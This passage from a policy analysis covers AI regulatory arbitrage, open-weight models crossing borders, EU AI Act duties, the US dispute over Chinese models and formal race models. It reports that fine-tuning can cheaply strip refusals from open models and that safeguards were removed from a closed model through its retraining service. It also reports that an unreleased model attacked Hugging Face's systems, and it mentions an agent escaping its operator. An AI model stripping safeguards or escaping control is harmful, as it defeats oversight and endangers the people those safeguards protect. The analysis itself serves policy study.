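The clearest threats to relocate over AI safety law come from California. In 2024 its legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not exempt a company. Governor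 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in September 2025 he signed the milder Transparency in Frontier AI Act. No leading developer is known to have left the state because of it.

Wiener's reply is right about where a company is legally based, but Kwon was warning about people leaving. A would-be founder, or an engineer choosing between job offers, can go elsewhere without any firm announcing a relocation. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened.

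In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California in case the state blocked their plan to restructure the company, which a charity controlled. OpenAI denied having any plans to leave, but the possibility became a bargaining point. When the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted a revised plan that October, he listed a commitment to stay in California among the concessions the state had won.

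In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas, and called a Californian law on schools and pupils' gender identity the last straw. A month later he came out in favour of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. A count of technology companies leaving California would include both moves, though neither had anything to do with AI safety rules.

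### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

In June 2026 Austria tried to attract a frontier developer to a place with stricter AI law. After the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pröll urged member states to explore establishing the company in the EU and offered "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values" to suit it.

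The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that Pröll did not say in the letter how the EU could host Anthropic, and that he acknowledged people would doubt whether it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately comment. The US government lifted the restriction within weeks.

The invitation is therefore weak evidence of what companies would do, though it is better evidence of what governments think companies want. Pröll was betting that a developer might accept the EU's AI Act in exchange for protection from sudden orders. Toma also notes the irony that a law with a reputation for driving companies away had become a selling point. A developer choosing a country cares how predictable the rules are, as well as how strict. This counts against many possible havens, where a ruler or minister can change the terms overnight.

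### Where a developer would go

A developer that did want weaker safety rules would have many places to choose from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, in places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how AI is used. They include the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

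In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the official texts for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a jurisdiction as having no provisions in an area only after completing a fixed search, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

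Of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents, only 85 (22 per cent) are binding law in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. Ten jurisdictions have none of their own, including France and Germany, where EU law applies directly. The table gives figures for some of the other jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions found | Binding provisions | Binding duty on developers to test models |
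|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | No |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | No |
| India | 20 | 1 | No |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | Yes |
| Israel | 8 | 0 | No |
| South Africa | 0 | 0 | No |

Most binding provisions do not apply to the company that builds the model. All 12 British ones are in two laws, on online safety and on crime and policing, and Brazil's 18 come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules. Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide duties for developers to assess large-scale risks, and only they have binding duties to test models. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a testing duty, but its findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as one. France and Germany are covered by the EU's duties, which leaves 16 jurisdictions a developer could choose where neither duty applies.

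Even the EU and South Korea differ on which models to regulate most strictly. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. South Korea sets the threshold at 10^26 and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be in the EU's strictest class but not in South Korea's.

The United Arab Emirates is probably the most plausible haven, because it has capital, energy and large data centres under construction. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The country's two binding provisions are both in the data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial laws, so they would not ordinarily apply to a developer in Abu Dhabi. Emirati documents also contain most of the sample's prohibitions on AI escaping human control,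 but all except the two in the free zone are guidance.

The United Arab Emirates is less permissive than its two binding provisions suggest. The mapping classifies provisions by their legal form, but Schwab and colleagues report that banks treat the Emirati central bank's guidance as binding because they could lose their licences for ignoring it. Japanese companies likewise understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers left out defence and national security law, and they relied on AI-assisted translation, with further checks, for Arabic texts. The country also has two of the four specialised AI bodies in the sample with enforcement powers, so it could tighten its rules quickly.

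The Emirates also need American chips, which require American export licences. A company that moved to Abu Dhabi to escape a US federal safety rule would therefore need the US government's permission to get its chips. A company escaping a Californian or European rule would find it easier, provided the US government did not object.

Weak rules alone are not enough to attract developers. South Africa has no provisions in any of the four areas, and it withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, but it has a history of long power cuts and nobody seems to expect a frontier developer to move there. Canada is a more realistic destination. It has cheap hydroelectricity and many AI researchers, and a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is commercialisation. However, Canada would be under pressure to adopt strict rules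 if the United States did so and wanted its neighbours to follow.

The sample also omits some important places, including Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, where Chinese companies have already trained models. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted general AI laws with duties for developers but have not passed them, so some of today's gaps may close.

### Why there are more threats than moves

No well-documented case involves a frontier developer moving its headquarters, researchers and training to another country to escape safety rules. Manus moved for capital and foreign markets, Alibaba and ByteDance rented computing abroad to get access to chips, and Musk cited a law on schools as his reason for moving. The clearest case involving a safety law, OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, was a warning rather than a move. Because warning is easier than moving, legislators have good reason to discount the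 next such warning.

The rules so far have mostly been mild, and a company will put up with a small cost for a long time rather than move. A move pays for itself after M ÷ ((1 − s) × C) years, where M is the one-off cost of moving, C is the yearly cost of a rule, and s is the share of that yearly cost that remains after the move, for example because the rule also covers sales in the country the company has left.

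Suppose that moving costs $5 billion and that a company would still bear 80 per cent of a rule's cost after it moved. If the rule requires tests and reports that cost $200 million a year, moving saves $40 million a year and takes 125 years to pay off. If the rule stops the company from training its next model and costs it $20 billion a year, moving saves $4 billion a year and pays off in 15 months. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could stay under the first rule and leave under the second. We can therefore infer very little about how companies would respond to a cap on training from how they respond to reporting duties.

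Moving is also likely to get easier. Each large data centre built outside the United States gives developers another place to train without waiting for construction. Companies can put their next site abroad and keep the old one, which looks like ordinary growth. If a company's threat to leave persuades a government to drop a rule, the company no longer has a reason to go, so counting moves would miss the most effective threats.

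The most useful evidence would come from a rule that banned developers from building models above some level of capability. Schwab and colleagues recorded 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions, but none takes effect at a set level of capability.

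## Open-weight models that cross borders

A developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't need to move to another country, because users take the model there. Premise (3) of the objection is that open weights spread capability across any border. If so, a country could impose binding rules on every developer in its territory and still be exposed to the models that other countries allow their developers to publish.

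### From a release in Beijing to a server abroad

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3, announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. In those eleven days, only the Chinese government could have ordered the company not to publish. Other governments could at most have threatened it, for instance with sanctions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that they focus more on matters such as content control and intellectual property than on testing for unexpected behaviour.

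Developers usually publish open-weight models through an online repository. The best known is Hugging Face, an American company that hosted more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). If the US government ordered Hugging Face to remove a model, most businesses would lose a convenient, trusted source, but anyone who already had the files could upload them to a site in another country. China also has its own repositories.

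Downloading a model takes only a good internet connection and enough disk space. Sharma doubts that an American ban on downloads would be lawful, and says this is why Congress has restricted only what governments buy and use. In December 2025, for example, Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

Many users then alter the model, mostly for harmless reasons such as training it on their own customer records. The altered version can carry a new name and no record of its origin. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on one of Moonshot's models. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A regulator can easily reach a company like Anysphere once it knows what to ask, but it has little chance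 of finding someone who alters a model at home.

A user needs to own or rent chips to run the model. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a US ban could reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out much of the world's computing. Gomes cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with suitable chips. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. A ban that both countries enforced would therefore cover a large part of the market. However, a cloud company does not ordinarily know which model a customer is running, and small models don't need the cloud. Free programs let people run compressed versions on consumer hardware, where nobody else can monitor them.

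The easiest companies to regulate are thus those between the developer and the user. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends focusing on the firms that provide access to models. These firms serve nearly all legitimate users, but a determined person can use open-weight models without them.

Unlike an open-weight model, a closed model can be withdrawn by the company that runs it. In June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreign access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A letter could not have made Kimi K3 unavailable in the same way after 27 July.

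### What a developer gives up by publishing

To prevent misuse, a company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, check what users type and what the model answers, close suspicious accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights, only the training goes with them. The other safeguards are on the company's own servers, so they don't apply to copies run elsewhere.

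The new owner can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Gomes cites, found that this can take minutes. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional report on the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests before it was altered and between 3 and 6 per cent afterwards. The alteration cost an estimated $4,400. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for their own purposes, and that standard tests often miss the change.

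MacCarthy replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, so the possibility is no reason to exempt open ones from safety rules. He is right that it doesn't justify an exemption, and researchers have removed safeguards from a closed model through the retraining service its developer sold. But that developer could see the retraining job, refuse the next one and fix the model for all users. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an open model can only release a new version and hope that people switch, and those who want the flaw will keep the old one.

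Developers can prohibit some uses in a model's licence, but these prohibitions are hard to enforce. Meta's licence for its open-weight models forbade military use, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used the models anyway.

### Who is responsible under European law

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which is usually the developer. These duties apply wherever the provider is based if it places the model on the EU market, which can include releasing it for free. Providers have fewer duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

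| Provider's duty | Closed model | Model with a free and open-source licence | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
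| Test the model, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a model needs both published weights and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. European Commission guidelines rule out licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission. Sharma reports that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate their own agreement with Moonshot, so K3 would probably not qualify.

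The last row of the table matters most for dangerous capabilities, but a strong open model can fall outside it. DeepSeek's V3, the model from which it made R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts its training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to identify the danger first, and the weights may already be public by then.

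Enforcement against a foreign developer depends on what the developer has to lose in Europe. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, would take these penalties seriously, but a start-up with no European customers might not. Even a developer that complied could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. The EU's voluntary code of practice reflects this limit. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recommends the same core precautions for open and closed models, but encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

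Some developers may forbid the use of their models in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's duties itself. This rule is sensible because it places the duties on a company that EU regulators can reach.

Someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the altered version only if the change is significant. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would be about 3.3 × 10^24. At $2 per chip-hour, the $4,400 spent on Zhipu's model would buy 2,200 chip-hours, or very roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, about a thousandth of the threshold. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous alterations are among the cheapest.

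Other rules partly fill the gap. The Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, fall on the companies that supply or use the finished system, and a revised EU directive on product liability covers companies that deploy altered models. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators should focus mainly on finished systems and their uses. One general-purpose model can write children's stories or assess loans, they argue, so rules on the model itself tend to be broad but shallow. People can also retrain a model without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer may not know what they are doing. Regulating finished systems suits businesses with customers and a registered address, but it offers little help against an attacker abroad.

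### The dispute over Chinese models in the United States

Kimi K3 made Chinese open-weight models an urgent issue in Washington in July 2026, and some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using them. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios's reporting, describes a milder combination of limits on government purchasing, security warnings and regulatory pressure. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. Sharma also mentions the idea of an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

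The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosted. It began with 25 signatories and, according to Microsoft, now has more than 270. The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and universities use advanced AI without training their own, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and help defenders find flaws. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control models after releasing them, but they reject a ban as the remedy.

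Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that a ban on business use would be pointless for safety, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, perhaps in secret, a danger that exists whether or not anyone publishes weights. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

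China first replied through its press. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper, accused Amodei of invoking national security to defend a monopoly. Its author wrote that both American and Chinese developers use distillation, but Americans call it engineering when they do it and theft when the Chinese do. Two congressional committees later asked the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese models. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for Americans.

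In their report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, think AI would be harder to remove because a company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products.

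According to the report, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

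It is less clear that American companies depend on Chinese models. DoorDash said that replacing one model could take six months but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately, which is very different from having to replace a telephone network. Airbnb says its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. That probably overstates their share of the whole market, since many large customers buy directly from American developers. But even a US government website has used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

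The chairmen's security evidence is more troubling. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity any longer. But five months is hardly different from six, and it fits the lags other researchers have measured. The problem is that either lag gives defenders very little time.

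*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's twelve recommendations, including an American programme to build open models, systematic testing of Chinese ones and an "AI bill of materials" that would record which models a product contains. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These measures would make businesses less dependent on China and let them know which models they are running, but would not stop a criminal from downloading one.

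The administration had done little by late November. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found in October that the administration had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation. AsiaOne reports that officials were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because new restrictions might anger both industry and Beijing. According to MacCarthy, the government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. An American developer therefore faces more scrutiny if it keeps its weights private than if it publishes them, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

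### Who gains from open weights

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the motives on the American side. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and it plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open ones. Microsoft gains either way because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and also rents out computing to people who use open models. Meta's free models make it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. Venture capital firms need cheap models for the start-ups they fund. DoorDash and SpaceX, which owns Anysphere, also signed the letter.

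OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations near $1 trillion. Investors would pay less if free models were almost as good. OpenAI did sign later, which suggests that commercial interest does not fully determine a company's position. Anthropic's proposals on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, although compulsory testing would also apply to its own models. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (*Tom's Hardware*) that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

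Chinese developers also publish their models out of self-interest. Sharma reports that Alibaba uses free models to attract customers to its cloud business, and that Moonshot's revenue from paid access has tripled since it released K3. The Chinese government wants an open-source ecosystem with international influence. We can't tell from these motives whose safety claims are true, but they are a good reason to trust test results more than assurances.

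### Can restricting open models make people less safe?

Gomes argues that cutting off access to open-weight models can weaken oversight, at least if governments offer users no supervised alternative. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so their governments and companies rely on models that others publish. If rich countries cut off the supply, these users may turn to informal copies or to foreign providers with less oversight. Activity would continue at the same level, but regulators would see less of it.

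His evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and in a survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns model weights or shows how many people complied.

Whether a rule reduces total danger depends partly on leakage, the share of a regulated activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping or becoming safer. Suppose a share L of some risky use moves to places nobody monitors, where each use is k times as dangerous, and the rest stops. Total danger then falls if L × k is less than 1. If a fifth of the use moves and becomes three times as dangerous, danger falls by 40 per cent, because 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If half of it moves and k is still three, danger rises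 by 50 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured L or k for open-weight models.

Leakage rates surely differ between users. A hospital or an airline would obey a ban, so its leakage would be close to zero, but it was never likely to launch a cyberattack. A criminal gang would ignore the ban. A ban on business use would therefore barely change the amount of misuse, as Amodei says, and it would burden people who were doing no harm.

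The industry letter's argument about defenders is stronger in some fields than in others. China Daily reports that an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face's systems. Investigators tried several closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the forensic work, so the investigators finished it with Zhipu's open GLM-5.2. The open model clearly helped defenders in this case, although closed developers could also solve the problem by giving trusted investigators a less restricted version.

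Attackers may have the advantage in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine programme takes years even if everything goes well. Software companies, by contrast, can often release a fix within days. Openness could therefore make people safer from hackers but less safe from pandemics, so a single rule for all open models would be wrong for one of these risks.

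Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This is a serious objection to a purely American restriction. It also restates premise (3), since it assumes that one country's rule fails because another country keeps publishing. Anyone who accepts the objection should therefore be more interested in an agreement with China.

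MacCarthy thinks people give up on enforcement too quickly. He argues that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals still get them, and that a ban on models that fail a safety test would likewise drive those models underground, where ordinary companies would not use them. The comparison works well for harms that need many offenders, because making access harder reduces their number, but badly for harms that a single determined group could cause, because the ban would have to stop almost everyone. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach offshore facilities and concludes that the United States needs China's cooperation.

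The arguments against restricting open models are therefore convincing for broad bans, especially bans on business use, but weak for a requirement to test the most capable models before release. Such a requirement would not affect most open models. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, in which test results determine how open a model can be.

### What slows the spread

Open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, so they do not spread the newest capabilities across borders immediately. Leading developers can use the delay to warn governments and help patch vulnerable software. The delay is of little use against a danger nobody knows how to counter, and it does not help small organisations that never install the patches.

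Large models also need a lot of hardware. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at four bits each, fill 500 gigabytes. That would take 16 high-end gaming cards with about 32 gigabytes of memory each, or seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per chip, running one copy on the data-centre chips would cost $14 an hour, which a criminal group could easily afford.

Developers may also stop publishing model weights. Meta kept one version of its Muse Spark model closed, though it plans to publish the next version's weights. Chinese licences have become stricter, and the Chinese government has considered restricting exports of the country's most advanced models. The supply of open-weight models could shrink quickly because it depends on a few companies. In the most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model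 came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

If those companies stopped releasing open weights, the models already in circulation would remain but slowly fall further behind, and defences could then catch up with them. A government worried about open weights should therefore care a great deal about the next release, which a few developers and their home governments can still prevent.

### Harms that domestic law cannot keep out

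In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. South Korea legally requires developers to test their models, but this could not prevent the use of a model that a company in another country had already published. The model's contribution is uncertain, since a skilled attacker might have succeeded without it, but the case is close to what premise (3) predicts.

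The premise is strongest for harms of this type, where the person running the model needs no permission from the victim's country. They include cyberattacks, fraud and forged images from abroad, and perhaps eventually biological weapons. They would also include an AI agent that escapes its operator's control in one country and attacks computers in another. A country can strengthen its own defences against such harms, but its rules on developers and businesses give it little protection.

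Many other harms require somebody local to use the model. A foreign model cannot reject a loan application in Lyon or control a power station in Ohio unless a bank or a utility installs it. A domestic regulator can inspect and punish that bank or utility, or a company that puts insecure AI-written code into its products or mishandles customers' data. It can do so wherever the model came from, provided it can find out which model the company is using. Premise (3) therefore gives no reason to think that national law must fail to address these harms.

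## How competition leads developers to cut safety

Premise (4) of the objection holds that unregulated rivals put pressure on developers that stay where they are and obey the law. This is true only if competition makes developers less careful and a rule that binds only some of them gives the others a useful advantage. Most formal models cover only the first condition.

### A race that a careful team can lose

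In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

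In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

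The result depends on what the teams know. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses s = µ ÷ (en), capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader wins with s = Δ ÷ e, the most careful it can be without tempting the runner-up to undercut it. The table applies these formulas to a few cases.

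| Maximum capability µ | Enmity e | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. So does a higher µ, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety. The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, since a team that might already be winning has little reason to take risks. More teams usually add risk, but in the last two rows, five teams are safer than two if each knows only its own capability. This is because only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

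This model has no places, regulators or moving costs, and teams choose only their safety level. It therefore can't show that developers will migrate to places with weaker rules, although people sometimes cite it for that. It supports premise (4) but is not evidence for or against premise (2), that developers can move out of reach.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a weighted lottery between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is here the mathematical constant. A higher m makes a lead in k more decisive. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent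 if m is 6 and over 99 per cent if m is 50.

Risk generally rises with m, because a higher m means that cutting corners does more to raise the chance of victory. Public information can raise or lower risk, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. In the main numerical example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of a close race with Sputnik. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Such cases don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

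AI developers know a lot about each other because anyone can measure the models they release. The leaders are also close together. It is less clear whether the race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states tend to see a race as decisive when they expect rapid progress. If so, slow progress should make developers more careful. But if slow progress also brings more rivals close to the leader, as premise (1) predicts, it gives developers a reason to be less careful. We can't tell from the models which effect is larger.

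### Two firms that can slow down together

In the models so far, each competitor chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The model uses these variables:

- Each firm's speed is between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability Aᵢ is the sum of its past speeds.
- The frontier A is the capability of the firm that is ahead.
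- The safety threshold X is the highest capability that is currently safe. It rises at a steady rate g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve.
- D = A − X is the distance by which the frontier has outrun safety.
- The hazard λ(D) is the rate at which disaster strikes. It is zero if D is zero or less. Above that it is λ₀ + φ(D), where λ₀ is a possible jump at the threshold and φ(D) starts at zero and never falls as D grows.

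A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Until then, firm i earns e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which two firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. Under pacing, a firm that is ahead may wait for the other to catch up. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

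| Effective hazard | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Patterns that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β, and if both pace, at g(α − β). The lower cutoff is the difference between these rates. Below it, the danger is too small to justify giving up that growth. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because its rival's growth does not fall too. This is the upper cutoff, above which the danger is large enough to justify slowing down even if the rival races.

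In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing but may race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader expects its rival to keep racing. If the leader waits for the rival to catch up and then resumes racing, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. If it races at once, it earns 0.3448, and this 1.5 per cent difference is enough to keep it racing.

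This region fits what the companies' leaders say. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents, and a company risks little by voicing support. But if the leaders mean it, they may need only a way to assure each other that they will all slow down, whereas in the low-hazard region they would need a rule that forced them to.

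Hidden capabilities make that assurance harder. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to produce profits and risk, only after a delay of L. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival can respond. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. In the middle region, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough (this result also assumes that the hazard never exceeds a ceiling). Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually adds risk, but the teams in their model learn how close a rival is and can't use that information to enforce restraint.

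In this model, slower AI progress helps if safety research keeps its pace, because g, the rate of safety progress relative to the fastest possible AI development, then rises and the cutoffs fall. But safety research that depends on access to better models would also slow down, which would cancel some of the benefit.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that firms know the hazard. Real developers have to guess it, and a developer that guesses too low will race even if the true hazard is high enough to make pacing more profitable. The model's firms also care only about disasters that end their own profits, so nothing in the model would restrain a developer whose product helped criminals but left its revenue intact.

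*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of losing decides whether each side moves first, because a catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it and so cancels out when each compares moving first with moving second. This is persuasive if the rival would create the same risk anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk doesn't cancel out, because a leader that slows down lowers it for as long as its rival stays behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, since it makes catastrophe more likely and winning may not bring a decisive advantage. Even if that is right, firms that don't believe it may still race.

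### An estimate of how much racing adds

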